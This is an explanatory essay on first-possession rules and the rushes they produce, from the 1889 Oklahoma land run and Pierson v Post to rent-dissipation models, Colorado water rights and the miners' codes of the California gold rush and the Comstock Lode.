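# First-possession rushes for new resources, from land runs to orbital slots and space probes

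## First possession and how a rush begins

First possession is the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes it in the way the law recognises. The rule decides who keeps a fish from the open sea, and it has also decided who holds farmland, mineral deposits and positions for satellites. A rush happens when many parties race to claim a newly opened resource. At noon on 22 April 1889, a cavalry bugle sounded on the border of the Oklahoma district, in what was then Indian Territory, and thousands of settlers set off on horseback, in wagons and on foot to claim farms and town lots. By sundown, as the reporter Howard wrote in *The Rush to Oklahoma* (1889), at least ten thousand people were camping at Guthrie, a railway stop that had no residents at noon.

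### Ways of assigning what nobody owns

Lawyers call a thing without an owner *res nullius*, and a thing whose owner has given it up *res derelicta*. Under Roman law, anyone who took possession of either became its owner. Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, finds the same principle in everyday life, where drivers respect the claim of whoever reached a parking space first.

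A government that wants to avoid a race can allocate the resource in other ways. In a lottery, it picks the holder at random, so being first gives no advantage. In an auction, it sells the resource to the highest bidder. Under administrative choice, officials pick the holder by a test such as need, merit or past use. Under shared ownership, a group holds the resource, keeps outsiders away and sets rules for its members.

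Shared ownership differs from open access, in which nobody can exclude others from using a resource. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, point out that the ecologist Garrett Hardin confused the two in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". Hardin described English village pastures as open to all, but they belonged to specific groups of villagers.

Economists have often recommended auctions over first possession, because the bidder who expects to earn most from a resource will usually offer most for it. But to hold an auction, the government must first take control of the resource, learn enough about it to describe what it is selling, run the sale and protect the buyers afterwards. In Bouckaert's extreme example, the auctioneer of an invention would first have to invent it. Lueck and Miceli make a similar point about undiscovered sunken treasure, and add that interest groups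 will try to shape an auction's rules in their own favour. First possession needs much less administration, which helps explain why it is so common where governments have little information or control.

The methods can also be combined. Regulators who cap the catch in a fishery often allocate quotas in proportion to each boat's past catch. Lueck and Miceli class this as first possession because the quotas go to the established boats, even though officials allocate them.

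### The claiming act

First possession cannot work until people know which act counts as taking possession, known as the claiming act. In *Pierson v Post* (1805), New York's Supreme Court of Judicature had to decide which act established possession of a fox. Lodowick Post was chasing it with friends and hounds on vacant land. Jesse Pierson, a young schoolteacher walking home, killed the fox and carried it off, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*. Post sued and won before a local justice, and Pierson took the case to the higher court.

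The majority found for Pierson. Daniel Tompkins wrote that pursuit alone gives a hunter no property in a wild animal. The hunter does not have to seize it. A mortal wound is enough if he keeps up the chase, and so is a net or trap that makes escape impossible, because either brings the animal within his "certain control". Tompkins gave certainty and public peace as his reasons, since he expected many quarrels if merely seeing, flushing out or chasing a fox could support a lawsuit.

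Henry Brockholst Livingston dissented. Foxes raided farmyards, so the public gained when hunters killed them, and he doubted that anyone would keep hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end. He would have given the fox to a pursuer with a reasonable prospect of catching it.

In *Property and Persuasion*, the legal scholar Carol Rose (1994) builds an account of possession on this case. She finds two principles in it, clear notice to others and reward for useful labour, and shows why the second is hard to apply alone. If effort earns the fox, the hunter's right might begin when he starts the chase, when he gathers his dogs or even when he buys them. She solves this by treating possession as a form of communication, so that the labour the rule rewards is largely the work of making one's claim plain to anyone else who might want the thing.

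Rose tests the idea on *Brumagim v Bradshaw* (1870), a dispute over land in San Francisco's Potrero district. One side traced its title to George Treat, who had mended a fence across the neck of the peninsula and grazed livestock behind it. The other side answered that the fence had a gap, that people could land by boat, and that grazing no longer suited land beside a growing city. The court told the jury to consider whether Treat's acts had given the public enough notice that he had taken the land. Rose argues that grazing bears on that question because an outsider who sees a few cows on prime waterfront may well think the lot is abandoned.

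Clear claims also keep people from wasting work on plots that others own, and show them whom to approach if they want to buy. Rose (2014), in *The Law Is Nine-Tenths of Possession*, adds that possession in law generally means acting as an owner would, and that force alone decides the matter only where law is weak or absent. So a stake in the ground helps a claimant only where courts or neighbours already accept stakes as a sign of ownership.

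The timing of the claiming act matters as much as its clarity. Killing a fox signals possession unmistakably, but it comes at the end of the chase, when several hunters may already have spent the day on the same animal. Whalers adapted their rules to this problem. For the docile right whale, as Bouckaert recounts, a crew owned the animal only while its harpoon line held the whale to the boat. The sperm whale could dive and sink a boat that stayed attached, so the crew whose harpoon was in the whale kept its claim even after the whale broke loose, as long as the crew stayed in fresh pursuit. In 1992 a US court moved the claiming act earlier still by letting a salvage company establish rights in a sunken treasure through live pictures from remote cameras, which the court called "telepossession".

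### Stocks and flows

A claim can cover a whole resource, which economists call a stock, or only what someone takes out of it, which they call a flow. A settler who stakes a plot of land claims a stock, and with it every future harvest. A fishing crew claims a flow, one catch at a time, and the fish still in the sea belong to nobody. Oil is also claimed as a flow under the old common-law rule of capture, which gives each barrel to whoever brings it to the surface.

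The cost of keeping others out usually determines which kind of claim people can make. Lueck and Miceli give the example of the American bison. A rule could in principle have given the first claimant a whole living herd, but nobody could afford to guard a herd roaming open country, so hunters owned only the animals they killed. The choice also depends partly on the law, as it does with water. Some jurisdictions let landowners own whatever groundwater they pump. Others give the first user a lasting right to a measured quantity each year, which turns a flow into something much closer to a stock.

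The two kinds of claim lead to different races. When the prize is a stock, people spend effort on getting there first, but the race can leave the resource itself intact, and the winner then has a reason to look after it. When the prize is a flow, people keep racing for each new unit. A crew that leaves a fish to grow may lose it to another crew, so everyone takes more and sooner, and the stock can run down. Both races can use up the value that made the resource worth having, a loss economists call rent dissipation.

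Someone who wins a stock does not have to repeat the effort of claiming it every day. For minerals and water, however, the law often adds a use condition, which requires the owner to use the claim by a deadline or lose it.

### What opens a resource

Many resources lie unclaimed for a long time because claiming them would cost more than they are worth. Lueck and Miceli describe this with a simple model. Suppose a resource yields a net income of R a year, growing at a rate g that is lower than the interest rate r. The right to hold it forever is then worth R/(r − g) today. If C is the one-off cost of making a claim that others will respect, being first becomes profitable once R/(r − g) is greater than C.

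For example, a hypothetical plot that yields $100 a year, growing 2% annually, is worth about $3,300 at 5% interest. If a secure claim costs $5,000, nobody will claim the plot. If the yield doubles, the plot is worth about $6,700 and people will want to claim it. They will also want to claim it if the yield stays the same but the cost of claiming falls to $2,000.

New technology can change either side of the comparison. Radio made once-useless frequencies valuable, and satellites did the same for orbits. A price rise changes only the income. The economist Harold Demsetz described such a case among the Indigenous people of Quebec whom Lueck and Miceli call the Montagne. Before Europeans began buying furs, anyone could hunt beaver. After the fur trade raised the animals' value, families came to hold rights to particular beaver populations. The account includes no rush, which suggests that a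 rise in value can lead to orderly ownership instead.

A change of law can open a resource overnight, because the law decides whether a claim is valid. New techniques and higher prices usually reach people at different times, but a government can set one opening date for everyone, which makes a sudden rush much more likely. Some of the Oklahoma settlers had waited on the border for years, according to American Heritage, before Congress passed an opening bill and President Benjamin Harrison set the date.

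Oklahoma also illustrates the remaining trigger, the removal of people who already held the resource. The Creeks had ceded about 1.39 million acres of the district that opened in 1889, and the Seminoles had ceded the other 495,000, both under treaties of 1866. Even Wicks, a settler who took part in the run and wrote of Native people with contempt, recorded in *The Opening of Oklahoma* (1926) that tribes had been "coerced into a sale" at fifteen to thirty cents an acre.

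The label "unowned" was therefore often false, or true only in the legal system of the people doing the taking. Bouckaert notes that land throughout the American West was unowned in US law, though not necessarily under tribal systems. The choice of which acts counted as a claim helped to hide this difference. In *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court heard a dispute between people who had bought land from Indian tribes and people who held title to it from the United States. Those with US title argued that the tribes had never done enough on the land to own it. Chief Justice John Marshall decided for them on other grounds, including conquest. Rose thinks their argument nonetheless fitted the common law of possession all too well, because that law recognized the signals of farmers and traders who marked out fixed plots. A people who moved with the seasons could hold a territory for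 generations without doing anything an English-trained judge would recognize as a claim. Some eastern tribes did farm and live in villages, but English settlers gave them only limited recognition for it.

### The case for the first taker, and the people who come later

The best-known moral argument for rewarding the first taker comes from the English philosopher John Locke. His *Second Treatise* (1689) starts from a world that God gave to everyone in common and asks how one person could come to own a part of it. Each person owns his own body, and therefore his labour. Someone who gathers acorns has mixed his labour with them, and this makes them his. He may take only what he can use before it spoils, and he must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Likewise, a man may own as much land as he can till and use. Locke also thought that a hunted hare already belonged to its pursuer, which agrees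 with Livingston's view of the fox.

Locke also held that enclosing land benefits other people. A farmer who gets as much from ten cultivated acres as he could from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres back to mankind.

Many have criticised the step from labour to ownership. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea thereby comes to own the sea. A deeper difficulty is that when one person encloses a field, everyone else acquires a duty to stay off it without having agreed to it, including people who were far away or not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains that Immanuel Kant, who took this problem seriously, allowed people to take things on their own initiative but held that such a taking is only provisional until a civil constitution settles who owns what on terms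 fair to all.

Locke anticipated the objection. He replied that if people had needed everyone's consent before eating, they would have starved amid plenty. This is a good answer to anyone who demands consent in advance, but it doesn't address Kant's position, under which people may eat now and the distribution of property remains open to later review.

Locke's other reply was that latecomers lose nothing so long as enough is left, just as nobody suffers when a stranger drinks from a river. This reply is weakest in a rush, because people race when they expect the good plots to run out. The race therefore suggests that the first takers will not leave enough, and as good, for the rest. *The Problem of Property* (2024) takes the case for non-owners further, arguing that labour contributes too little to give one group an exclusive claim to all the land.

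The Lockean argument also depends on who came first. Locke wrote of "vacant places of America" and doubted that hunting or nomadic peoples owned the land they roamed. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one of the main uses of his theory today is to defend the property rights of Indigenous peoples, who can say that they possessed the land first and others took it from them.

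According to Munzer's *Property* (1998), few thinkers now defend first possession as a justification of property in its own right. The remaining defence is mostly practical: the rule costs little to administer, can give clear titles, and rewards people for finding and developing things. These benefits vary a good deal from one rush to another, and there are four questions to ask about each. What counts as a claim? How do people race to make one, and what do they spend or lose in the race? Where does the rule fail, for instance because people cheat at the start or file claims only to resell them? What did governments, or the claimants themselves, put in its place?

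## Why races for claims waste value

A claim first becomes profitable when the resource's value, R/(r − g), exceeds the claiming cost, C. The claimant would usually gain more by waiting longer, but if anyone may claim, whoever waits risks losing the resource to someone else. *Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel 1968) studied this problem for inventions, and *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock 1986) applied the same reasoning to land.

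### The best date and the race date

Suppose at first that only one person can make the claim. If she waits a year, she gives up that year's income, R, but earns interest of rC on the money she would have spent on the claim. She does best to wait while R is below rC and to claim when the two are equal.

If a plot costs 100 to claim, the interest rate is 5%, and the plot's income grows 3% a year, the best time to claim it is when its yearly income reaches 5, which is a year's interest on 100. The plot is then worth 5/(0.05 − 0.03), or 250. Subtracting the claiming cost leaves a surplus of 150, which economists call rent.

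Now suppose that many people could claim the plot, each at a cost of 100. Anyone who moves a day before the first claimant's chosen date gets almost the whole 150. The first claimant therefore has to move earlier, and her rivals then have the same reason to move earlier still. They stop only when the plot is worth exactly what it costs to claim, which happens when R = (r − g)C, or at an income of 2 in the example.

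At 3% growth, income takes about 30 years to rise from 2 to 5, so the winner has claimed the plot about 30 years too soon. Lueck and Miceli's formulas for the two dates put them ln(r/(r − g))/g years apart. The winner ends up with no surplus. He has spent 100 on a plot that brings in 2 in its first year, when the same money would have earned 5 elsewhere. Valued on the day he claims, the early shortfalls total about 33 and so do the later gains, so they cancel out.

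The cost of claiming does not affect how premature the race is, but the growth rate does. At 1% growth the race is 22 years early, and at 4% it is 40 years early. Faster growth, which rapid AI progress might bring, would make races more premature unless interest rates rose too.

In Haddock's example, farmers in the East earn 200 a year from their labour and equipment. The potential yield of a vacant western farm rises by 10 each year, both before and after it reaches 200. Ideally, a farmer would move west in the year it reaches 200. With a discount rate of 10%, someone will move ten years earlier and accept only 100 in the first year, because another farmer would already have the land by the ideal date. Haddock sees the same waste when students queue before dawn for free football tickets.

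Haddock explains why adding competitors to a race for a resource does not help, though it usually does in a market. A firm that enters a monopolised industry pushes the price down, and buyers gain more than the monopolist loses. A newcomer to a race brings buyers no such benefit. He is trying to take a resource that someone else would have claimed, and all the competitors use up labour and equipment trying to get there first.

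A fixed opening date stops people from claiming decades early, but they can still compete on speed. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, adapted Barzel's model to this kind of race and tested it on more than 73,000 homestead claims. They found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, as the theory predicts. A larger prize justifies more effort.

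Economists disagree about how much real races waste. Anderson and Hill (1990), among others, criticized homesteading as a wasteful race in *The Race for Property Rights*, but Lueck and Miceli also cite studies of homesteading, broadcasting, patents and mining that found very little waste. The simple model predicts a total loss because it assumes that all claimants are alike, which is often untrue.

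### When rivals differ

*The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) presents models in which claimants can avoid some or all of this loss. Suppose one person can claim the plot for 100, while her nearest rival would have to spend 150. The rival breaks even only when the income reaches 3, so the lower-cost claimant can wait until it is just under 3, claim a plot worth almost 150 and keep a surplus of about 50.

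She still claims 17 years before the best date, but on the day she claims, waiting 17 years to collect 150 would have been worth only about 64 to her. She loses a little over a fifth of the plot's potential value by racing this rival, whereas she would lose all of it against an identical one. If the rival's cost were 250 or more, she could wait for the best date and lose nothing.

| Nearest rival's cost | Income when claimed | Years before the best date | Surplus when claimed |
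|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 150 | just under 3 | 17 | about 50 |
| 200 | just under 4 | 7 | about 100 |
| 250 or more | 5 | 0 | 150 |

Differences in what people could earn from the plot, or in how fast they expect its income to grow, have the same effect. The race also depends on what claimants know about each other. In the example, she claims early because her rival might otherwise get there first. Lueck and Miceli point to models in which everyone knows everyone else's costs. In those models the race never starts, because the high-cost claimants know they would lose, so they stay out.

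A cost advantage may not last, however. If the rival copies the cheaper method, the two have equal costs and the full loss returns. Lueck and Miceli expect differences in talent and luck to preserve some of the gap, but they expect any particular head start to shrink as others learn how the leader did it.

This gives lawmakers a reason to recognise a claim early, while one claimant is still well ahead. Lueck argues that the law tends to assign possession when the differences between claimants are greatest. Livingston's rule for the fox would have worked this way. A hunter whose hounds are close behind a fox has a large lead over everyone else, and if the law protects that lead, other hunters have little reason to join the chase. But people may then race to start the chase instead, so an early claiming act helps only if few people can perform it.

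### Racing for a flow

The timing model describes a race for a stock. When people race for a flow under the rule of capture, most of the loss comes from too many people taking it at once.

A hypothetical fishery shows how this happens. A boat costs $20,000 a season to run, and its catch is worth $100,000 minus $1,000 for every boat in the fishery. With 40 boats, each catches $60,000 worth of fish and makes a profit of $40,000, for a total of $1.6 million. The owner of a forty-first boat would make $39,000, so she joins. But her boat also reduces the value of each of the other 40 catches by $1,000, a total of $40,000, so the fleet is worse off. New boats keep arriving until there are 80. Each then catches $20,000 worth of fish, which just covers its costs, and the total catch is worth a third less than it was with 40 boats.

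The loss is complete only when many users have similar costs. If some boats are cheaper to run than others, their owners still make money under open access. Lueck and Miceli add that these owners have a reason to oppose any change to the rules, even one that would benefit the fishery as a whole.

Governments often start by limiting the total catch. If they close the season once the fleet reaches the limit, each crew tries to land as much as possible before then, in a race known as a fishing derby. The limit may protect the fish, but owners buy faster boats and more gear to catch the same number. Haddock explains that if a limit makes each fish more profitable, the extra profit attracts more investment in the race until that profit is gone. Individual quotas remove much of this pressure because other boats can't take an owner's share before the owner uses it. Libecap (2006), in *Rights-Based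 Management of Tuna Fisheries*, cites research showing gains from such quotas in the Pacific Northwest halibut fishery. But governments are often slow to adopt them. According to *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights*, formal property rights usually arrive late, after uniform rules have failed to stop people from overusing the resource in ways the rules don't cover.

Landowners above a shared oil reservoir face a similar race. Each has a reason to drill more wells and pump faster, since oil left in the ground may come up through a neighbour's well. Haddock notes that fewer wells, pumped more slowly, would make the field's output more valuable overall. By racing, the owners pay for unnecessary wells and reduce what the field can yield.

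### When a rush creates value

Water rights in the American West are a counterexample to the bleakest version of the theory. Under the riparian rule, the owners of land beside a stream share the use of its water. That did not suit Colorado, where settlers needed to carry water to dry fields some distance away. The territory, and later the state, instead adopted prior appropriation, under which the first person to divert water and put it to a beneficial use gained a right to that quantity, ahead of everyone who came later.

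Leonard and Libecap (2019), in *Collective Action by Contract*, studied more than 7,000 Colorado water rights dating from 1852 to 2013, using data on each right's location, date and size, the irrigated acreage, and the money invested in infrastructure. They found that prior appropriation increased investment. Settlers could base contracts with one another on rights to definite quantities that were safe from later claims, which made it easier to pay for ditches and dams together. The irrigated farming that followed contributed up to 16% of western states' income by 1930. Formal contracts made less difference where people already had strong habits of cooperation.

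An earlier draft, *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* (Leonard and Libecap, 2015), explains why the rush itself need not have wasted this value. In the standard model, many identical people compete for a uniform resource that is small relative to their number. But Colorado had many possible sites for diverting water, and few settlers arrived in any one year. Nobody knew at first which sites were best, so a settler who missed one could look for another that seemed just as promising.

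Early claims also produced information. In the draft's model, a newcomer can either follow earlier claimants or search for an unclaimed stretch of water. Following leaves her with less water, but she can learn from those already there and may be able to use their ditches. If newcomers cluster around existing claims even though less water remains, the earlier settlers must have made claiming easier for them. Barzel's model leaves out this benefit because later claimants in it learn nothing from earlier ones.

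Leonard and Libecap say the argument holds only if settlers could discover a site's important features, those features stayed the same, and neighbours respected one another's claims. Drought broke the first two conditions. Someone who saw a stream in a wet year could not know how little water it might carry in a dry one, so people claimed too much and built more ditches than the streams could fill.

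Getting others to respect a claim also took effort. In 1870–71 the Union Colony, a settlement on the Cache la Poudre River, dug a canal to irrigate 60,000 acres. A company with a later claim then built a canal upstream and intercepted the colony's water. Disputes like this led Colorado to define water rights more precisely, and an 1879 law directed district courts to rank the users of each stream by date.

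The evidence that secure rights encouraged investment is stronger than the evidence that the rush was harmless. Farmers may have spent too much or come too early to get their rights, even if they invested heavily afterward. The evidence also compares prior appropriation with riparian rights, which suited dry land badly, so it does not show how well an auction would have worked. Diverting water under prior appropriation could also damage the stream it came from.

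A government may also want people to come early. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard 2026) argues that homesteading helped the United States establish sovereignty without military force by bringing millions of people into particular areas. If so, premature settlement had a public benefit that the timing model leaves out and that offset some of the loss, though it benefited the United States and not the Native peoples already living there.

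### Lotteries, auctions and use conditions

A lottery does not reward speed, so the winner can leave the plot idle until its income reaches 5, provided the title is secure and carries no deadline. The US government used both rushes and lotteries in Oklahoma Territory, and *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) analyses them with a single model.

The new waste comes from the applications. Suppose the plot carries its full surplus of 150 and each application takes 1 in time and paperwork. If anyone may enter, entering is worthwhile until there are about 150 applicants, who together use up the whole surplus. Charging a fee is less wasteful than demanding paperwork, because the government can spend the money. Strictly limiting each person to one entry also helps, though it gives people a reason to recruit relatives or set up companies to enter for them. A random winner is unlikely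 to be the person who could make the most of the plot. The winner can sell it to someone who would, but the prospect of resale attracts more applicants.

In an auction, the same surplus goes to the government. If the auction took place at the best date for development, bidders would offer up to 150 for the plot. If it took place 30 years earlier, they would offer about 33, and the buyer would still wait to develop the land. Haddock adds that someone who knows the land is worth more than others think can outbid them and begin when she judges best. Under first possession, she might have to rush in early because she could not be sure when the others would move.

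Lueck and Miceli treat the choice between an auction and first possession as a trade-off between the government's administrative costs and the likely waste of a race. An auction may also shift the race from individual claimants to governments, since each government has a reason to take control of a resource first if it can profit from selling it. Haddock observes that force still decides such contests, which limits what an auction can achieve where no government has undisputed authority.

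Auctions can also discourage discovery. If a fifteenth-century king had announced that he would auction any newly discovered lands, his subjects would have had little reason to look for them. Haddock thinks the king could have sold the right to explore instead. For inventions, Haddock accepts first possession but wants the title to expire, as a patent does.

An expiry date makes the prize smaller, so people have less reason to race. In the running example, a title lasting about 25 years would be worth exactly 100 when the income reached 5. Identical rivals would then claim the plot on the best date, and the public would receive the income after the title ran out. A shorter title would make them claim too late, and a longer one too early. To choose the right length, the government has to know the costs and growth rate in advance. It also has to avoid starting a new race for the plot when the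 title expires.

Use conditions address a different problem, which arises when making a claim costs far less than using the resource. Suppose that someone can reserve a plot by filing a form that costs 1, and spend the other 100 only when she develops it. The right to develop the plot is worth 150 on the best date for development, and at 5% interest it is already worth 1 a century earlier, so people have reason to file as much as 100 years ahead. Many will file paper claims, meant only to hold or resell a place, and anyone who wants to use the plot will have to find the holder and buy the claim.

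A deadline for use makes most of these filings pointless, but it also brings back premature development. If claimants must develop within five years of filing, identical rivals will file about five years before the income reaches 2, then spend the 100 when it does, still some 30 years before the best date. The alternative is an annual fee for holding a claim, which makes it expensive to file long in advance but does not force anyone to build too early.

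Rules that require claimants to use a resource can also encourage them to do just enough to satisfy an inspector. Colorado's beneficial-use rule, under which unused water rights lapsed, kept people from claiming whole rivers and let later arrivals see how much water remained. But a farmer who learned to manage with less water had a reason to keep diverting the full amount, in case the state decided she had abandoned the rest.

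## Miners' own rules in the California gold rush

On 24 January 1848, James Marshall found gold on the American River in California while building a sawmill for the rancher John Sutter. The United States was about to take the territory from Mexico. Under Mexican law, a miner could apply for a deposit and keep it by working it regularly, but on 12 February the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished that procedure without replacing it. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, concludes that from then until 1866 the miners were trespassing on federal land.

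Nobody could remove the miners. A soldier earned $7 a month, and so many deserted for the goldfields that Mason could not carry out his threat to arrest trespassers. The federal government had already failed to control lead mines in the Midwest, much closer to Washington. It leased them from 1824 in return for a 10% royalty, but gave up in 1846 after years in which people refused to pay, according to the economic historians Karen Clay and Gavin Wright in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012).

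Sutter tried to collect a share of the gold. He promised local Native people $200 a year in goods to respect his property, then used the agreement to demand up to half of what miners found near the mill. He later lowered his demand to a third. In the summer of 1848 a party from Oregon refused to pay him anything, and the charge ended.

### From a hole to a claim

At first, most miners owned only the gold they had already dug up, so they raced to extract gold rather than to claim the ground it lay in. In another chapter of Cole and Ostrom's collection, the legal historian Andrea McDowell describes a man who struck gold while digging a hole for a tent pole. About forty others were soon digging around him, and he had no right to keep them away.

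Some miners formed companies that shared food and equipment but let each member keep the gold he found. According to Umbeck, this led members to spy on one another and crowd around any rich spot, sometimes with four or five men in a circle six feet across. Partnerships built around a cradle, a wooden box on rockers that washed gold out of gravel, worked better. Two to four men could run one efficiently by taking turns to dig, carry and rock. They split the gold equally, so no partner gained by beating another to it. But the finder kept any nugget over half an ounce, which he could easily have hidden from the others.

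California had between 5,000 and 10,000 miners by the end of 1848, and anyone who felt crowded could move upstream. The next year, nearly 40,000 people reached San Francisco by sea alone. Miners came to treat a hole and the ground right around it as taken while someone's tools lay in it. McDowell compares this to a café, where a coat will hold an armchair while its owner fetches another coffee, but not all afternoon.

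### A camp code

As the camps filled up, miners wanted firmer rules. One of the original forty-niners described how his camp made them. About a week after the first strike, two miners whose diggings had come close together argued over how large a claim could be. Friends of one of them went around the camp, which by then had at least fifty people, asking for a meeting that evening. The miners elected a chairman, marked out a district about three miles by two, and set the size of a claim.

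The code of Jackass Gulch, which Umbeck reprints as typical, allowed each person "one claim by virtue of occupation", no more than a hundred feet square. A buyer needed a bill of sale certified by two disinterested people. Claimants had to post a notice on the claim and renew it every ten days until there was enough water to wash the gold. After that, a miner who was absent for five days without a reasonable excuse, such as illness or an accident, lost the claim. A jury of five settled disputes.

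Other camps chose different claim sizes. The earliest codes allowed plots of ten to fifteen feet square, about as much ground as a miner's hole already took up. In 1856 the miners of Kelsey allowed 100 feet by 50 in a newly discovered ravine, but 150 by 60 on ground already worked. Kelsey also let a miner buy a second claim, so its limit applied mainly to the ground he could take for free.

The work requirement was an unusually strict use condition, with a deadline of days instead of years. A miner who missed it could lose his claim to the next person who wanted it. People called this claim-jumping, but it was lawful if the claim had lapsed, and Clay and Wright describe it as the most common way of acquiring a claim. They counted the provisions in 52 codes written between 1850 and 1852:

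| Provision | Number of codes (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Maximum claim size | 52 |
| Limit on claims held by occupation | 47 |
| Work requirement | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer | 36 |
| Marking of boundaries | 30 |
| Procedure for disputes | 24 |
| Extra claim for a discoverer | 10 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

Clay and Wright think that miners relied on custom where a code had no rule. Miners may also have ignored rules that a code did contain. Limbaugh (2022), in *Mining Camp Democracy*, examined thousands of claim records from two later gold camps, Bannack in Montana and Boise Basin in Idaho. Miners held an average of 3.5 claims each in the Montana records and 1.5 in the Idaho records, while the recorders, who kept the claim books, averaged 21 in Montana and 23 in Idaho. One Montana recorder, Leonard Gridley, held claims on 113 veins in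 a single district, although codes in the region commonly allowed one claim per person. He later sold his holdings for $15,000.

Gridley's holdings look like claims held only on paper, which the work requirement was supposed to prevent. But the records date from 1862 to 1865, when speculators were seeking deep veins. Holding dozens of claims would have been harder in a crowded Californian gulch where other miners were waiting to jump them.

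### Force, fairness or turnover

Umbeck explains the codes as a substitute for fighting. Nearly every miner carried a gun. If they were about equally good shots, the larger side would win any fight, so a majority vote would produce the same result without one. In later work, which McDowell summarises, Umbeck used this idea to explain the size of claims. A miner could spend his time digging or fighting for more ground. He would stop fighting once the extra ground was worth less to him than the digging he missed, and the codes set claims at roughly that size. The work requirement kept enough men in the district to defend one another's ground.

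Umbeck's evidence includes nearly 200 codes, all of which miners adopted by majority vote. He also quotes a miner's account of a river bar where the first arrivals had taken large claims. Newcomers soon outnumbered them and voted to cut each claim to forty feet, and the owners had to accept it. Claims also tended to be smaller on richer ground, as the theory predicts, because more people would be willing to fight for it. But miners who wanted to give everyone an equal chance would also have made claims smaller on richer ground, so this pattern cannot show whether force or fairness determined their size.

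Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims, but this does little to weaken Umbeck's theory, since he expects rules to replace fighting. McDowell's more serious objection is that a man who starts a gunfight risks his life, and there is no obvious way to weigh that risk against a few lost hours of digging. Without that comparison, the theory can't predict how large a claim should be.

In *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions in the California Gold Fields*, Zerbe and Anderson (2001) attribute the miners' rules to shared ideas of fairness. These ideas gave the miners focal points, solutions obvious enough for strangers to settle on without much bargaining. Most miners already believed in first come, first served, and in rewards that matched a person's work. They also knew how to elect officials and hold jury trials. Zerbe and Anderson drew on accounts in which miners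 praised the claim system for giving everyone an equal chance and stopping a few capitalists from taking over the diggings.

McDowell accepts that miners valued fairness but doubts that it explains the rules they chose. Americans in the East also thought their property law was fair, and it let owners buy as much land as they liked and leave it idle. She argues that the customs of 1848 came before any meetings and became the baseline for later codes. Claims based on first possession and use also appeared in Brazil in the 1980s and in other modern gold rushes, among people who knew nothing of California's rules. The gold rushes in Australia and Canada are weaker evidence, because the authorities there copied California. She concludes that geology matters most, because gold that anyone can reach with cheap tools draws crowds that nobody can keep out.

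The miners also had an existing model to follow. Henry Halleck, a lawyer, wrote in 1860 that they had largely adopted the mining law of Spain and Mexico, in which discovery gives a title and continued work preserves it. Few Mexicans attended the early meetings, but they had more mining experience than most of the Americans. Mexican practice helps explain how the miners learned of a rule that may have suited the goldfields because of their geology.

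Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law*, question whether the codes gave miners secure property rights. They see the gold rush as a race to find a small number of very rich deposits. A miner usually worked a claim just long enough to learn that it was poor, then looked for another, so he expected to need claims that others had abandoned. Anyone mining in a district could normally attend its meetings, whether or not he held a claim, and newcomers had no reason to vote for rules that let the first arrivals keep everything.

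The codes largely support this. At Poverty Hill and two neighbouring camps in 1851, seven of the nine articles imposed restrictions or duties on claim holders. At Gold Mountain, a code of December 1850 let holders leave their ground unworked until the following April, but under a revised version they could lose their claims if they failed to record them by October 1851. Whether a miner kept his claim often depended on whether he had abandoned it, yet only four of the 52 early codes defined abandonment, and constant disputes and lawsuits followed.

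Clay and Wright's account fits the ordinary miner's claim better than Umbeck's argument that rights were secure. Umbeck points out that people paid thousands of dollars for some claims and spent heavily on ditches and sluices that might not pay off for years, which suggests that some miners expected to stay. But many of the larger projects belonged to companies formed to divert rivers or dig tunnels, and McDowell treats these separately from the small surface claims that most of the codes governed.

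The rules made disputes easier to settle but did not limit how many people joined the rush. According to McDowell, most miners lost money even at the height of the rush.

### From camp rules to federal law

In 1851 California's legislature told courts to decide mining cases by local miners' customs, unless these conflicted with state law. The rules became much more detailed on Nevada's Comstock Lode, a belt of gold and silver ore. Libecap (1979) traces their development there in *Government Support of Private Claims to Public Minerals*.

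Until 1859 about a hundred prospectors worked the area under verbal agreements. After they found the lode that January, a miner's daily yield jumped from $5 to as much as $100, and by 1861 the population had reached 20,000. The new Gold Hill code let each claimant take 300 feet of a vein and follow it underground, even beneath someone else's land. If he did $15 worth of work per share within 90 days, he could hold the claim for 18 months, much longer than a Californian gulch miner could.

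Before miners knew where the ore was, a vague claim was useful because they could stretch it over a neighbour's discovery. When the Union and Princess Company struck ore, for example, the Yellow Jacket company next door broadened its own claim to cover the strike. Owners of proven mines, by contrast, asked for clearer rules and courts that could enforce them.

The Comstock's output rose from $257,000 in 1859 to $16 million in 1864. Over the same years, territorial and then state courts replaced the miners' courts. The legislature required written contracts for sales, let judges send surveyors into disputed mines, and set a time limit on reviving old claims. By August 1864, more than 300 cases were waiting for just three judges, who resigned that month after a public campaign against them. Libecap estimates that the leading mines spent at least $4.5 million on lawsuits, or 11% of their production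 costs.

In his view, the law became more precise as the ore became more valuable. The timing supports him, but the mine owners' political influence also mattered. They backed Nevada's statehood partly because Congress was considering whether to tax the mineral lands or sell them, in one proposal by auction, to help pay for the Civil War. William Stewart, who had been a lawyer for leading Comstock mines, became one of the state's first senators and helped defeat these plans. In 1866 he replaced the contents of an unrelated bill with a mining law, which Congress passed.

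The 1866 act opened federal mineral land to US citizens and people who had declared their intention to become citizens. It recognised claims made under local rules and charged no royalty. A claimant could also buy full title for $5 an acre plus the cost of a survey, but Umbeck reports that only four claims had gone through the process by 1867. California's gold output barely changed after the act. On the Comstock, Libecap's index of four mining stocks rose from about $600 to $974 in early 1866 after an ore strike, but did not clearly move when the act passed in July. Investors apparently thought the existing local rights were good enough, or cared much more about where the ore was.

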